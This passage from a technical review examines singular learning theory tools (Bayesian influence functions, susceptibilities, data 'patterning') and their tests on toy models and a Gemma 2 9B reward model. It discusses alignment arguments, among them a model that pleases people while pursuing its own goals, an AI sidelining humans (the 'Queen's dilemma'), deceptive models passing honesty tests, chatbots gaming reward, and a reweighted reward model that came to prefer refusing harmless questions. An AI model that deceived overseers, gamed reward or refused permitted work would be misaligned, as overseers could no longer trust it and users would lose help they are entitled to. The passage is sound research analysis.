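In principle, the covariance also picks up effects beyond curvature, but it is unclear how much they matter in practice. In Pythia-1B, curvature explained nearly all of the change in predictions as long as the weights stayed close to their trained values. If that also holds for covariances, a sampler that stays close to those values will give little more than a damped influence function. A sampler that moves farther away may add new information or only error.

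### Accuracy and cost

To test accuracy, Kreer and colleagues retrained an image classifier with about two million parameters on many random subsets of CIFAR10. They checked how well each method had predicted the retrained networks' losses on test images. The classical method was EK-FAC, a leading approximation that splits the Hessian into small blocks to make it easier to invert.

The Bayesian method did about as well as EK-FAC. It was slightly better when the set of training images was small and slightly worse when it was large, though the second difference was within the margin of error. Both were better than two methods that need less compute, including one that compares the gradients of two examples. EK-FAC was about five times faster than the Bayesian method.

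When Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Pythia-14M, training it further on new data, the Bayesian method predicted the results less accurately than EK-FAC. They attribute this to the difficulty of sampling from a language model's posterior.

The Bayesian method becomes faster than EK-FAC as models get larger, and it was about 100 times faster for the largest Pythia models in the comparison. EK-FAC has to approximate and invert the Hessian before it can produce any scores, and the compute this takes grows with the cube of a layer's width. The Bayesian method skips this step, but it has to evaluate every training and test example at every sample.

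That comparison used only 400 training sequences and 18 test questions. This favors the Bayesian method, because EK-FAC's preparation is worthwhile when one needs many scores. Kreer and colleagues also could not feasibly retrain the large models, so nobody knows how accurate either method was on them. The Bayesian method therefore has its largest speed advantage on models where its accuracy is untested, and it did worse in the one language model where they tested accuracy.

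The method also works with any kind of layer, whereas EK-FAC covers only some. It gives the influence of every token on every other token from the same samples. In Pythia-2.8B, the strongest links included translations, such as "She" and the French "elle", and different ways of writing the same number, such as "3" and "three". These links make sense, but they don't prove that removing one text would change the prediction of the other.

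### Influence during training

Classical influence functions assume that training has reached a minimum. The Bayesian version can be calculated at any checkpoint, so researchers can use it to test whether an example matters more at some stages of training than at others. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, studied this in a toy model and in language models, and also looked at the period when induction forms.

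The two-layer model's response to repeated text was small for the first 2,000 steps and grew rapidly once the induction circuit began to form. An attribution calculated only at the end of training would miss this change. An example that helped build a circuit early on may have little influence once the circuit exists, because more examples of the same kind then change little.

### Networks trained on physical data

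It is hard to say what a small shift in text data towards legal documents means, but physical systems often have a natural parameter to vary. In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) used two simulated systems to test whether susceptibilities detect something that can be checked independently.

The first was percolation. Each site on a 16 × 16 grid is occupied with probability h, and only grids with a connected path of occupied sites from bottom to top are kept. A transformer with 15 million parameters learned to predict the grids site by site, starting from the bottom row. In the training data, h ranged from 0.35 to 0.6.

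The susceptibility of the loss to h was negative for low values of h and positive for high ones, and it shrank towards zero as training went on. At first the model fitted the middle of the range of h best, and later it fitted the whole range. This result gives no information about percolation, because most sites don't affect whether a path exists.

Hitchcock and colleagues therefore isolated the critical sites, those that must be occupied for a path to remain possible, given the sites the model has already seen. These sites contributed positively to the susceptibility at every h, and most when h was low. The researchers concluded that sparse grids are best for learning about paths. They then retrained the model on different mixtures of grids. It learned to produce connected paths sooner when the share of sparse grids was larger, and later when the share of dense grids was larger.

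This prediction about training came true, but it may not require susceptibilities. Paths in sparse grids are thin, so one might guess that such grids contain more sites where the path has only one way to continue. Hitchcock and colleagues also tried simpler measurements. The loss and the size of its gradient did not indicate the same result as clearly, but a comparison between the gradients at critical sites and at all sites showed some of the same structure.

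The second system was a box of colliding particles, and the transformer had to predict where they would be a moment later. The system had no natural setting to vary, so the researchers created one by giving more weight to states with large collision forces. This method works for any measurable property of the data. The susceptibility of the attention heads was positive early in training, which means more collisions would have raised the loss. It turned negative at about the time the model's errors on colliding particles fell sharply. When the researchers let all the weights vary, the susceptibility stayed flat.

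The errors on colliding particles were enough to tell when the ability formed. The susceptibility also indicated that the attention heads were involved, as expected, since only they can carry information from one particle to another. Hitchcock and colleagues chose their sampler settings using checks that didn't involve the susceptibilities, which guards against picking settings that give the desired answer. They did not systematically study whether other settings would give the same results.

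### Whether the network responds as the posterior does

A susceptibility describes how a posterior would respond to different data, whereas an engineer wants to know how the network would respond if its training continued or started again. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, points out this difference and adds that the framework of Baker and colleagues doesn't test whether the response is reproducible. The framework doesn't involve continuing the training several times, so it can't show whether two checkpoints differ by more than chance.

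Truong checked the reproducibility of such measurements on a small transformer that learned addition modulo 97. At each of 114 checkpoints, Truong tripled the weight decay for 200 steps, then let training continue. Each checkpoint had three such runs with different random batches, and each run was compared with an otherwise identical one without the change. Reproducibility was 0.934 after 500 steps, so differences between checkpoints were clearly distinguishable from differences between repeats, but it was lower at longer horizons.

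A second result suggests caution in comparing different training runs. Truong described each checkpoint by fifteen measurements of its weights, internal activity and gradients. These helped predict how the network would respond within a run, but they were much less useful for finding a checkpoint in another run that would respond the same way. They seemed to improve the matching by 16.1 percent over using only the loss and the size of the weights, but 30 percent of the placebo versions, with partly shuffled measurements, did at least as well. None of the fifteen measurements was a susceptibility, and Truong changed the weight decay rather than the data. The experiment therefore gives a reason to test whether susceptibilities can match checkpoints across runs, but it doesn't show that they can't.

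The retraining experiments address part of the criticism. Hitchcock and colleagues argue that their measurements deserve some trust because the measurements correctly predicted which training data would speed up learning. On CIFAR10, the Bayesian influence functions predicted the results of real retraining, and Kreer and colleagues repeated the whole experiment five times from different random starting points. The induction circuit also appeared in the response matrices of four separately trained models.

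These tests mostly concern networks trained from scratch, which the theory doesn't quite fit. The spring keeps the samples close to one trained network, so a local susceptibility can describe small adjustments to the solution the network has already found, but it can't show whether different data would have led training to another solution. The closest test of continued training is the fine-tuning of Pythia-14M, where the sampled responses predicted the outcome less well than EK-FAC did.

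## Retraining models on reweighted data

The direct way to test a susceptibility is to change the data and retrain the model. Wang and Murfet do this with patterning, a method that starts with a desired change in the model and finds a reweighting of the data intended to produce it.

Retraining gives stronger evidence than watching an unaltered training run, because the researchers control the data and predict the result before they see it. But a correct prediction doesn't show that the method works because of singular learning theory. Any other way of finding the right examples, including common sense, would pass the same test, so the experiments also need to compare the method with simpler ones.

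### From a target to a set of weights

Patterning has six steps:

1. Train a model on the original data.
2. Choose some observables, such as the losses on several benchmarks.
3. Sample around the trained weights and estimate the response matrix χ, here with one row for each observable and one column for each training example.
4. Choose a target dμ, which lists the desired change in each observable.
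5. Give example j the weight ρⱼ = 1 + α · (χ†dμ)ⱼ, where χ† is the pseudo-inverse of χ and α sets the strength of the intervention.
6. Train a new model, multiplying each example's loss by its weight.

With a few observables and thousands of examples, many reweightings would produce the same predicted change. The pseudo-inverse gives the one with the smallest sum of squared changes to the example weights. If no observable is redundant, χ† = χᵀ(χχᵀ)⁻¹. Each example is scored by how well its effects align with the target, after correcting for observables that tend to change together.

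Suppose there are three training examples and two benchmarks, and we want to raise the first loss by 1 and lower the second by 1:

| Example | Effect on loss 1 | Effect on loss 2 | Score | Weight if α = 1 | Weight if α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | 1 | −1/3 | 0.67 | −0.33 |
| B | 1 | −2 | 1/3 | 1.33 | 2.33 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A works against the target, so its weight falls, and B's weight rises by the same amount. C moves both losses the same way, so its weight stays the same. Multiplying the effects by the scores and summing gives +1 and −1, as intended. At α = 4, A's weight is negative, so training would have to make the model worse on A.

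The inversion can also magnify errors. If two observables respond in the same way to almost every example, moving them apart takes large changes in the examples' weights, and small errors in χ cause large errors in those weights. Adding a constant before inverting reduces this problem, but Wang and colleagues did not add one in *Patterning in Practice*, the largest test of the method.

### Blocking and speeding up a circuit

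Wang and Murfet's first experiment used the two-layer language model with 16 attention heads. Baker and colleagues had found that the second principal component of its response matrix distinguishes the induction circuit from the other heads, and repeated text from word endings. When the target is a single principal component, the pseudo-inverse returns the matching pattern in the data. Wang and Murfet therefore scored every training token on that component and changed the weight of those that scored as strongly inductive. They trained four models with each of the weights 0, 1, 2 and 4.

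Almost no induction heads formed with a weight of 0, but with weights of 2 and 4 they formed earlier and ended up stronger. The unmodified models typically had one induction head and sometimes two, while models with a weight of 4 often had three. Removing the inductive tokens also changed the heads' responses to numbers, word parts and opening brackets. On the original data, the unmodified model that Wang and Murfet checked had a lower loss than any of the reweighted ones.

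The direction of the effect is unsurprising, because an induction circuit does little to lower the loss when training gives no credit for predicting repeated text. A simple search for repeated pairs of tokens would probably have selected many of the same tokens with almost no computation, whereas computing the susceptibilities took about 500 times as much computation as training the model.

Wang and Murfet also edited the data by hand to change the "fins" in the plots of this model's susceptibilities. When they replaced each run of spaces with a single space, the fin made of spaces dispersed. When they turned about half of the closing curly brackets into runs of up to 50, a new fin appeared, ordered by how many of these brackets came before. The fins therefore reflect patterns in the data, although this experiment didn't use the pseudo-inverse.

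### Choosing between two rules

The second main experiment is closer to the theory because its observables are LLCs. The task, which Wang and Murfet took from Li and others, is to decide whether a string of parentheses is properly nested. The training data leave out every string that has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but isn't properly nested, such as "))((". A network can classify every training example correctly by checking the nesting or just by comparing the counts. Testing it on the omitted strings shows which rule it learned, because only the nesting rule rejects them.

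Since both rules fit the training data perfectly, the posterior should favour whichever has the lower LLC. To promote one rule, one should therefore change the data so that the other rule's LLC goes up. Wang and Murfet measured how 1,024 training strings affected the LLC of networks that had learned each rule, and looked for strings with very different effects on the two. Two types stood out:

- "Almost nested" strings, such as "(())))", are correct except for two extra closing parentheses at the end. They should raise the LLC of the nesting rule and so promote counting.
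- "Almost equal" strings, such as "))()", have counts that differ by two, and closing parentheses are in the lead for much of the string. They should raise the LLC of the counting rule and so promote nesting.

Instead of reweighting the existing strings, Wang and Murfet generated thousands of new ones of each type and put them in place of ordinary incorrect strings. They then trained 100 networks on each version of the data:

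| Training data | Mean accuracy on the omitted strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" strings | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" strings | 0.497 |

Both shifts went in the predicted direction, and in the second row all 100 networks learned to count. This is impressive because the added strings changed how the networks behaved on strings unlike any in training, even though both rules give the right answer on every added string.

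The measured LLCs support only half of the explanation. On the data with more "almost nested" strings, the LLC rose for networks that checked nesting and hardly changed for those that counted, as intended. On the data with more "almost equal" strings, the LLC fell for both kinds of network, although it was meant to rise for the counting ones. It fell further for the nesting networks, so the gap still moved in favour of nesting, as intended. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in data may have been too large for the linear approximation, which is plausible because they had removed two thirds of the original incorrect strings.

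The results can also be explained without λ. The string "(())))" breaks the nesting rule only at the end, where the counts are wrong as well, so comparing counts is an easy way to reject it. The string "))()" breaks the nesting rule at its first character, so training on it favors networks that keep track of order. Someone who thought hard about the task might have guessed which strings to add. Susceptibilities made that guess unnecessary, which would matter more in a task that is less well understood.

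### A biased reward model

*Patterning in Practice* moved from toy tasks to a reward model with 9 billion parameters. A reward model scores each answer a chatbot might write, and developers use these scores to train the chatbot. They train the reward model itself on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. The loss on a pair is −log σ(score of chosen − score of rejected), where σ converts the difference into a probability. In public data sets of this kind, the longer answer is the chosen one 56 to 63 percent of the time, and reward models exaggerate this bias toward length, so a chatbot trained on their scores can earn reward by writing longer answers.

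Wang and colleagues trained Google's Gemma 2 9B on 74,508 pairs from the Skywork preference data, after removing 2,504 pairs in which cutting off long prompts had made the two answers identical. They measured the bias with RM-Bench, a benchmark with 1,327 prompts in which every answer comes in three styles: short, long, and long with formatting. In the Easy comparisons the correct answer has the more elaborate style, in the Normal ones the styles match, and in the Hard ones the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. The original reward model was right 87.6 percent of the time on Easy and 42.4 percent on Hard, where guessing would give 50 percent.

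The observables were the losses on these three sets of comparisons. Wang and colleagues chose the target (2, −1, −2) for Easy, Normal and Hard, with α = 250, after trying various targets and strengths. The target deliberately makes the model worse on Easy, because much of its success there comes from style. They later tried a finer target with 15 observables, one for each combination of difficulty and five subject areas. They trained five models with each set of weights, and also tested them on a second benchmark, RewardBench 2. The accuracies, in percent, were:

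| Weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| 3 observables | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| 15 observables | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

With three observables, Hard gained 14.2 points (standard error 1.2), far more than the variation between runs. The gap between Easy and Hard shrank from 45 points to 17. However, Easy lost almost exactly what Hard gained, and Normal, where style is no help, fell slightly. The reweighted model therefore relies less on style but is no better at recognising correct answers.

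### Tracing a side effect

The averages hide large differences between subjects. With three observables, accuracy changed as follows:

| Subject | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5 → 65.5 | 73.2 → 74.3 | 29.9 → 65.9 |
| Code | 73.0 → 73.2 | 52.2 → 52.9 | 29.1 → 29.4 |
| Mathematics | 88.7 → 77.3 | 60.6 → 58.4 | 21.4 → 35.2 |
| Safety, should refuse | 99.1 → 92.8 | 98.6 → 99.4 | 96.9 → 99.8 |
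| Safety, should answer | 96.3 → 52.2 | 92.2 → 75.4 | 74.9 → 89.1 |

The bias disappeared in chat but did not change in code. The last row contains harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. On these questions, the bias reversed, and the model became much worse at preferring a full answer to a short refusal.

Each weight belongs to a particular pair, so Wang and colleagues could look for the cause in the training data. They searched for phrases typical of refusals and found 2,112 pairs in which the rejected answer was a refusal and the chosen one was at least twice as long. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole data set, and 27 percent had negative weights. Almost all came from a single source, and nearly all of those contained harmless requests that sounded harmful. Pairs with a similar difference in length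 but no refusal had an average weight of 0.56, so length explains about 60 percent of the reduction.

Wang and colleagues then set the weights of these 2,112 pairs back to 1 and retrained five models. The loss on the Easy version of the harmless questions shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3, and the loss on the Normal version from 16.8 to 4.5. The overall gain on Hard was slightly larger than before, at 14.6 points. This clean causal test shows that less than 3 percent of the pairs caused most of both losses.

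With 15 observables, the damage mostly disappeared without correction by hand. Accuracy on the Easy version of the harmless questions fell by only 1.7 points. However, the gain on Hard was smaller than with the weights that Wang and colleagues had corrected by hand, and the RewardBench 2 score fell by 4.3 points instead of 1.4.

The 15-observable weights make some sense, because they favour pairs from OffsetBias, a data set that other researchers built to counteract style bias. But they also reduce the influence of another source, Magpie Ultra, whose pairs on average improve the model on most parts of RM-Bench. Those pairs help most on Easy, which counts against them under this target. Giving less weight to generally useful data might be one reason for the fall on RewardBench 2.

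### The same weights on other models

Wang and colleagues also used the weights from Gemma 2 9B to train three other models, without computing any new susceptibilities. With the three-observable weights, the changes in percentage points were:

| Model | Easy | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | −17.7 | +16.0 | −3.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −14.0 | +14.2 | −1.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | −16.0 | +13.6 | −2.2 |
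| Llama 3.1 8B | −2.1 | +2.8 | −0.6 |

Transfer makes the method more practical, because the weights could be computed on a small model and used for a large one. It also raises a question about what the susceptibilities measure, since in theory they describe the posterior around one particular set of trained parameters, which the 2B and 27B models do not share. The weights must therefore capture something that all three Gemma models have in common. They can't describe only the data, because Llama trained on the same pairs and barely responded. Its standard error on Hard was 1.6 points, so even the small gain is uncertain.

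### How fair the test was

Wang and colleagues chose the weights to change the models' losses on the same RM-Bench comparisons they later scored. The models never trained on the benchmark's answers, but some of the improvement may be specific to its 1,327 prompts. Using half of the prompts to compute the weights and the other half to test them would have avoided this overlap.

RewardBench 2 is a more independent check, since its prompts appear neither in the training data nor in the observables. But Wang and colleagues looked at its scores when choosing the targets and strengths, so, as they acknowledge, it is a validation set rather than a true test. Training five models shows how much the result varies from run to run, but it doesn't correct for picking the best setting out of many.

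The intervention was also far too strong for the theory to guarantee anything. The linear approximation predicts that each loss changes by αβ times its target. With nβ = 300 and 74,508 pairs, β is about 0.004 and αβ is about 1, so the loss should rise by 2 on Easy, fall by 1 on Normal and fall by 2 on Hard. A model that guesses at random has a loss of 0.69, and no loss can fall below zero, so the predicted fall on Normal is probably impossible. Accuracy on Normal dropped a little. Wang and colleagues accept that the theory predicts only the direction of the change, and that its usefulness at this strength is an empirical finding.

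At this strength, roughly 3,900 pairs (5.3 percent) had negative weights. Wang and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected answers in these pairs and made the weights positive. With 15 observables, they did this for 18.1 percent of the pairs. The method therefore trains the model on thousands of reversed judgments as well as reweighting the data.

Swapping the chosen and rejected answers isn't mathematically the same as giving the pair a negative weight either. The swap multiplies the intended gradient by e^f, where f is the model's current score for the chosen answer minus its score for the rejected one. If f is 3, the gradient is about 20 times as strong as intended. Wang and colleagues call the swap a heuristic. Dropping these pairs instead of swapping them would show how much of the gain depends on reversed labels.

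### Whether a simpler method would do

In the closest published alternative, *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to reduce formatting bias in existing reward models without retraining them. They compared 500 pairs of answers that differed only in formatting, found the ten internal features that responded most strongly and consistently to the difference, and set those features to zero whenever the model scored an answer. Accuracy on Hard rose by 3.4 to 10.3 points in six models built on Llama.

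The largest gain on Hard that Wang and colleagues report for SteerRM is 13.2 points, from a version that used RM-Bench itself to find the features. Sun and colleagues report larger gains from taking features found in one reward model and switching them off in others. One model gained 14.2 points on Hard, and its overall accuracy rose from 70.5 to 71.1 percent. Another gained 28.4 points on Hard but lost 6.5 points overall. None of these was a Gemma 2 9B model, so the two methods have not been compared directly.

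Results on similar models are mixed. On a reward model built on Gemma 2 2B, SteerRM gained 5.7 points on Hard and lost 4.3 on Easy, while the transferred patterning weights gained 16.0 and lost 17.7. On Llama, SteerRM gained 9.2 points and the transferred weights only 2.8. Patterning also takes much more compute. The susceptibilities for Gemma 2 9B took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia's B200 chips, and every new target requires another training run. However, patterning is more flexible because it can target any bias that a benchmark measures, whereas SteerRM needs pairs of answers that isolate the bias.

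The most obvious simpler method is to reweight by length. Of the surface features Wang and colleagues checked, difference in word count correlated most strongly with the three-observable weights, though the correlation was only −0.23. Among pairs of similar length, the weights had almost no relation to formatting, so the method mainly acted on length even though the benchmark tests both length and formatting. As a control, they trained one model with weights based on length alone. Its accuracy rose by 30.0 points on Hard but fell by 41.3 on Easy and 9.4 on RewardBench 2.

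This length control was too strong for a fair comparison with patterning. A pair's weight became negative once the chosen answer's length advantage was about 0.4 standard deviations above average, although pairs more than one standard deviation from the average kept a weight of 1. If we scale the control's effects down until its gain on Hard matches the patterned run's 12.2 points in the same comparison, it loses about 17 points on Easy and 4 on RewardBench 2, while the patterned run lost 13.6 and 1.5. Patterning still does better, but by much less, and the real effects may not shrink in proportion. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a weaker length control might balance these gains and losses better.

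Better data would help more than either kind of reweighting. Liu and others trained reward models on 26 million curated pairs, and their 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 86.5 percent on Hard and 97.0 percent on Easy. They used about 350 times as much data, so the comparison isn't like for like, but it shows that a model can improve on Hard without getting worse on Easy, which patterning did not achieve. The two approaches could be combined.

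The most important missing comparison is with ordinary influence functions. Susceptibilities are essentially Bayesian influence functions when the observables are benchmark losses. Wang and colleagues kept their samples close to the trained model with a quadratic penalty of strength 50,000, so the noise can spread a model weight by only about 0.0045, compared with 0.1 in the tests on Pythia-1B. If the loss is nearly quadratic at that distance, ordinary influence functions might give almost the same data weights.

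In the percolation experiment, Hitchcock and colleagues compared susceptibilities with losses and gradients, but not with a full influence function. Others have already used influence functions to prune preference data, and Rosser and others used EK-FAC to find edits to training documents that would change a model's behaviour in a chosen way. Wang and colleagues discuss this work but did not run an influence-function baseline. Such a baseline could put EK-FAC scores for the same 74,508 pairs through the same pseudo-inverse and retrain. EK-FAC did well on Pythia-14M, so the outcome isn't obvious.

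## The case for using the theory in alignment, and the objections

Making a reward model less biased towards long answers is a small step towards aligning an AI system. Wang and colleagues treat it as a litmus test, because developers who can't control such a simple behaviour have little reason to expect to control the behaviours that matter. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) makes the wider argument for controlling behaviour through training data.

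### From training data to behaviour

They define alignment as ensuring that an AI system is trying to do what a human wants, and they leave aside the question of which human. Their argument has four premises:

1. Developers align models mostly by choosing what to train them on.
2. The training data shape the loss, the loss shapes the course of training, and training shapes the algorithms inside the finished model.
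3. Those algorithms determine what the model does in new situations.
4. Two models can do equally well in training while using different algorithms.

If the premises hold, good results in training and testing don't guarantee good behaviour after release, so developers who want such a guarantee would have to understand how data give rise to algorithms.

Timaeus calls the chain in the second premise the S4 correspondence because it links four kinds of structure: patterns in the data, the geometry of the loss, the stages of training, and the algorithms in the trained model. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues compare interpretability to learning to read and patterning to learning to write.

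The premise about data is true of the standard methods. In instruction tuning, developers train a model on requests paired with good answers, and in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) they use people's preferences between answers. But developers can also intervene in training in other ways. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, describes gradient routing, in which developers confine what a network learns about a chosen topic to a chosen part of its weights.

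Wang and Murfet's bracket networks are a clear example of different algorithms producing equal training results, since counting brackets and checking their nesting both fit every training string. The S4 correspondence is weakest in its middle link, between the geometry of the loss landscape and the model's development during training. Theorems show that data and architecture together determine the learning coefficient λ, but how far λ guides SGD is uncertain, and the LLC curves of language models don't show whether geometry drives development or only reflects it.

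Researchers can also study how training data affects behaviour without using the geometry, by changing the data, retraining and testing the result. The alignment argument therefore supports studying training data more strongly than it supports singular learning theory. The theory is worth the effort only if the geometry helps researchers find the right data or detect behaviour that their tests would miss.

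### How a simpler, misaligned solution could win

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also argue that training can go wrong even if the data specify the right behaviour perfectly. Suppose a developer writes a constitution for a model, with thousands of pages of guidance, and only a fully aligned model achieves the lowest possible loss. The guidance contains many exceptions and fine distinctions, so a model that follows it exactly may need a high λ. A model that follows a rough shortcut would have a slightly higher loss but a lower λ. The posterior then favours the shortcut as long as

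n / log n < (λ of aligned − λ of shortcut) / (loss of shortcut − loss of aligned)

For example, suppose the two solutions differ on only one training example in 10,000, where the shortcut's loss is higher by 1, and the aligned solution's λ is higher by 100. The posterior favours the shortcut until n reaches about 16.6 million, when the data include about 1,660 of these distinguishing examples. If they made up one percent of the data, the switch would come at about 117,000 examples, about 1,170 of them distinguishing. The number of distinguishing examples needed for the switch therefore depends mainly on the gap in λ, and a developer who can find and include more of them needs much less data overall.

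If the data contain no examples that distinguish the shortcut from the intended solution, the two losses are equal and the posterior favors the shortcut at every n. Its advantage grows with n, so more data of the same kind makes the problem worse. This situation worries many alignment researchers. In *Embryology of AI*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, host Nathan Labenz contrasts a model that is friendly because it shares human values with one that has learned to please people while pursuing its own goals. If both behave identically throughout training, only their complexity determines which one is learned, at least for a Bayesian learner.

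The argument assumes that the aligned solution is the more complex one. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues say this is reasonable to expect, but they don't measure it, and their main experimental example suggests the opposite. In the regression transformers of Carroll and colleagues, training first reached ridge regression, which had the lower estimated LLC and was also the solution that works on new tasks. The mouse trained by Elliott and colleagues fits the argument better, since the simpler policy sent it to the corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. A preference for simplicity can therefore help or harm, depending on which solution is simpler.

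Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also describe dangers that come from learning the data too well. Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom have argued that some subgoals are useful for almost any final goal, and a model might learn this pattern from data about the world. In a related case, Murfet's "Queen's dilemma", a superhuman AI learns that human decisions are comparatively poor and sidelines people without ever openly contradicting them. If such a pattern is real, learning it may lower the loss, so collecting more data or allowing more complexity wouldn't remove it.

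Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also suspect that alignment may be more fragile than capability. Deep linear networks learn the strongest patterns in the data earlier and more robustly. Other researchers have shown that further fine-tuning can easily undo a language model's safety training, which might mean this training creates only shallow structures. Pepin Lehalleur's group acknowledges that little is known about how well different structures survive a change in the data.

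### Three proposed uses

The proposed uses have reached models of quite different sizes:

| Use | Largest model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting changes during training | Pythia-6.9B for LLC estimates; a 3.4-million-parameter language model for a clear match with new abilities | Stages found after training had finished |
| Tracing behaviour to data | Gemma 2 9B | Retraining confirmed which pairs caused most of a side effect |
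| Designing post-training data | Gemma 2 27B, with data weights computed on the 9B model | Less bias towards style |

Labenz hopes that measurements during training could catch faults earlier than behavioural tests do, and gives Claude 4 as an example. While training the model, Anthropic accidentally left out a data set about harmful system prompts (the instructions that set up a chatbot's role), and the model learned to follow such prompts instead of refusing. Anthropic found the fault by testing the model's behaviour and then repaired it.

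A general LLC curve might not be enough to reveal the fault, because something had failed to develop. A developer would need to know what the curve should have looked like. An LLC measured on harmful system prompts would be more specific, but a developer who thinks of measuring it could also just test a checkpoint on those prompts. Detection would be most valuable for faults that nobody thought to test for, and existing studies have not shown that the LLC can find them.

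According to The Cognitive Revolution, Timaeus can identify the formation of important circuits in models with 7 billion parameters. Urdshals and colleagues' published comparison on Pythia-6.9B doesn't establish this, because it compared the LLC with compressibility, not circuit formation. In the same conversation, Murfet said nobody expects to see hundreds of clear steps in the loss curves or other measurements of large models. Researchers would have to look more closely, with measurements tuned to different kinds of change.

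Barez and colleagues are cautious about using the LLC to detect transitions. They accept it as an indicator of a model's effective complexity, but they call the evidence "largely retrospective" because researchers matched transitions to known events only after training. They write that nobody has yet used the LLC to predict a transition before it happened, and they say much the same of nearly all early-warning signals based on a model's internals.

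The tracing result is better established, because Wang and colleagues restored the weights of the suspected training pairs and most of the damage disappeared. But the case was fairly easy, because the harmful change was large and the pairs shared a recognisable pattern of refusing harmless requests. A harder test would use data whose effect a reader cannot see. Barez and colleagues describe work on subliminal learning, in which a model acquires another model's hidden bias by training on unrelated material such as number sequences. Susceptibilities measure an example's effect rather than its meaning, so in principle they could find such material where a human reader or a keyword search would fail.

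The evidence for designing data has a different limit. It comes from benchmarks of reward models, which only score answers. These benchmarks don't measure how a chatbot trained on those scores would behave, which is what matters to its users.

Other methods already serve similar purposes, and Barez and colleagues describe two of them. Deep Ignorance removed documents related to biological weapons from the training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models, which then failed to acquire the targeted knowledge. Persona vectors are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as sycophancy, and developers can use them before fine-tuning to flag examples likely to induce a trait. Neither method requires an LLC or a susceptibility, so both would make good baselines for the next experiments.

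Timaeus has proposed further uses, including measuring how vulnerable a model is to jailbreaks (prompts that get around its safety training), malicious fine-tuning and hidden backdoors. These uses would directly address the fragility of safety training, but they remain less developed than tracing and data design.

### Behaviour outside the training distribution

In *From SLT to AIT*, Lucius Bushnaq objects that alignment mostly concerns inputs that the developers did not foresee, and that Watanabe's formulas don't cover such inputs. His own error bound still holds when the inputs change, but only for a learner that keeps receiving correct labels.

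Bushnaq adds that the bound gets tighter if one can exclude some inputs in advance. For example, if an image classifier will never see pictures above a certain brightness, its behaviour on them doesn't matter. This helps much more with a machine in a controlled setting than with a chatbot or an agent on the internet, where the dangerous inputs may be ones nobody anticipated.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues instead want to find the algorithm inside the model and use it to predict what the model will do elsewhere. λ is too coarse for that. In one small regression transformer, the estimated LLC fell while the model got worse on unusually large inputs, but in Carroll's transformers, the solution with the lower LLC did better on new tasks. A fall in the LLC may indicate that the model has changed, but it doesn't show whether behaviour outside the training distribution has improved.

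Wang and Murfet's bracket experiment is the best evidence that the theory has something to offer alignment, because they used LLCs to choose data that changed how networks treated strings unlike any in training. But they had only two candidate rules to consider, and they knew both. Skalse's criticism that the theory doesn't explain why networks generalise well is stronger when nobody can list the candidate rules.

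### Complexity and values

Another objection follows from the definition of λ, which measures how precisely a solution's weights must be set. An honest model could have the same λ as a dishonest one, so a developer could not tell from even a perfect estimate which one she had trained.

Resolution conceded a version of this in June 2026. It wrote that the theory "cannot itself provide the full picture", because it might show when to intervene in training to influence a model most (the "knobs") but not what the model's behaviour should be (their settings). Resolution hopes to get the settings from scalable oversight, research on how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. One such method is debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides so that a person can judge the answer more easily.

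The theory might help oversight in return. A safe outcome of debate, in which neither side can gain by misleading the judge, is useful only if practical training reaches it. Resolution hopes that learning theory and game theory can show which outcomes training does reach. So far this is a research plan without results.

Susceptibilities answer part of the objection, because the observable can be the loss on any benchmark. A developer can therefore build her values into the benchmark and look for data that improve the score. But any faults in the benchmark will also affect which data she chooses. If a deceptive model passes an honesty test as easily as an honest model does, lowering the loss on that test gives no reason to expect more honesty.

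The bracket experiment suggests a way around this by comparing the LLCs of two models known to work differently. For deception, researchers would need an honest model, a deceptive one and a reliable way to tell them apart. They can create such pairs on purpose. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which one group gave a model a hidden goal and other teams tried to discover it. A planted goal may not resemble one that arises naturally, so a method that works on the first might fail on the second.

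### Reinforcement learning

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues themselves raise the next objection, that reinforcement learning doesn't supply independent examples from one fixed source. They expected it to become much more important than it was in early 2025, partly because of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1. They also list other problems with reinforcement learning, including internal representations that are harder for people to interpret and goals that fit training but fail elsewhere.

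Elliott and colleagues' regret version of the theory answers the objection that the theory can't handle reinforcement learning at all. But they tested it only on the mouse in its maze and left the reinforcement learning of large language models to future work.

The gap also matters for the reward-model result. Developers train a reward model on a fixed set of preference pairs, which suits the theory fairly well, but the theory doesn't suit the next step, in which a chatbot learns by reinforcement to earn high scores. Reweighting the pairs could remove one bias from the scores, but the chatbot might still find another way to earn reward without giving better answers.

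### Size and access

In February 2025 Timaeus acknowledged that its small-model results had not yet shown that the techniques would work on frontier models with hundreds of billions of parameters, or that they would make AI safer. It was optimistic because anyone who can train a model can also sample around its weights, and larger models had needed far fewer extra samples than their size suggested. This addresses the worry about compute, but the Pythia-1B results raise doubts about accuracy, because a sampler that runs on a feasible amount of compute can still leave the region where the model works.

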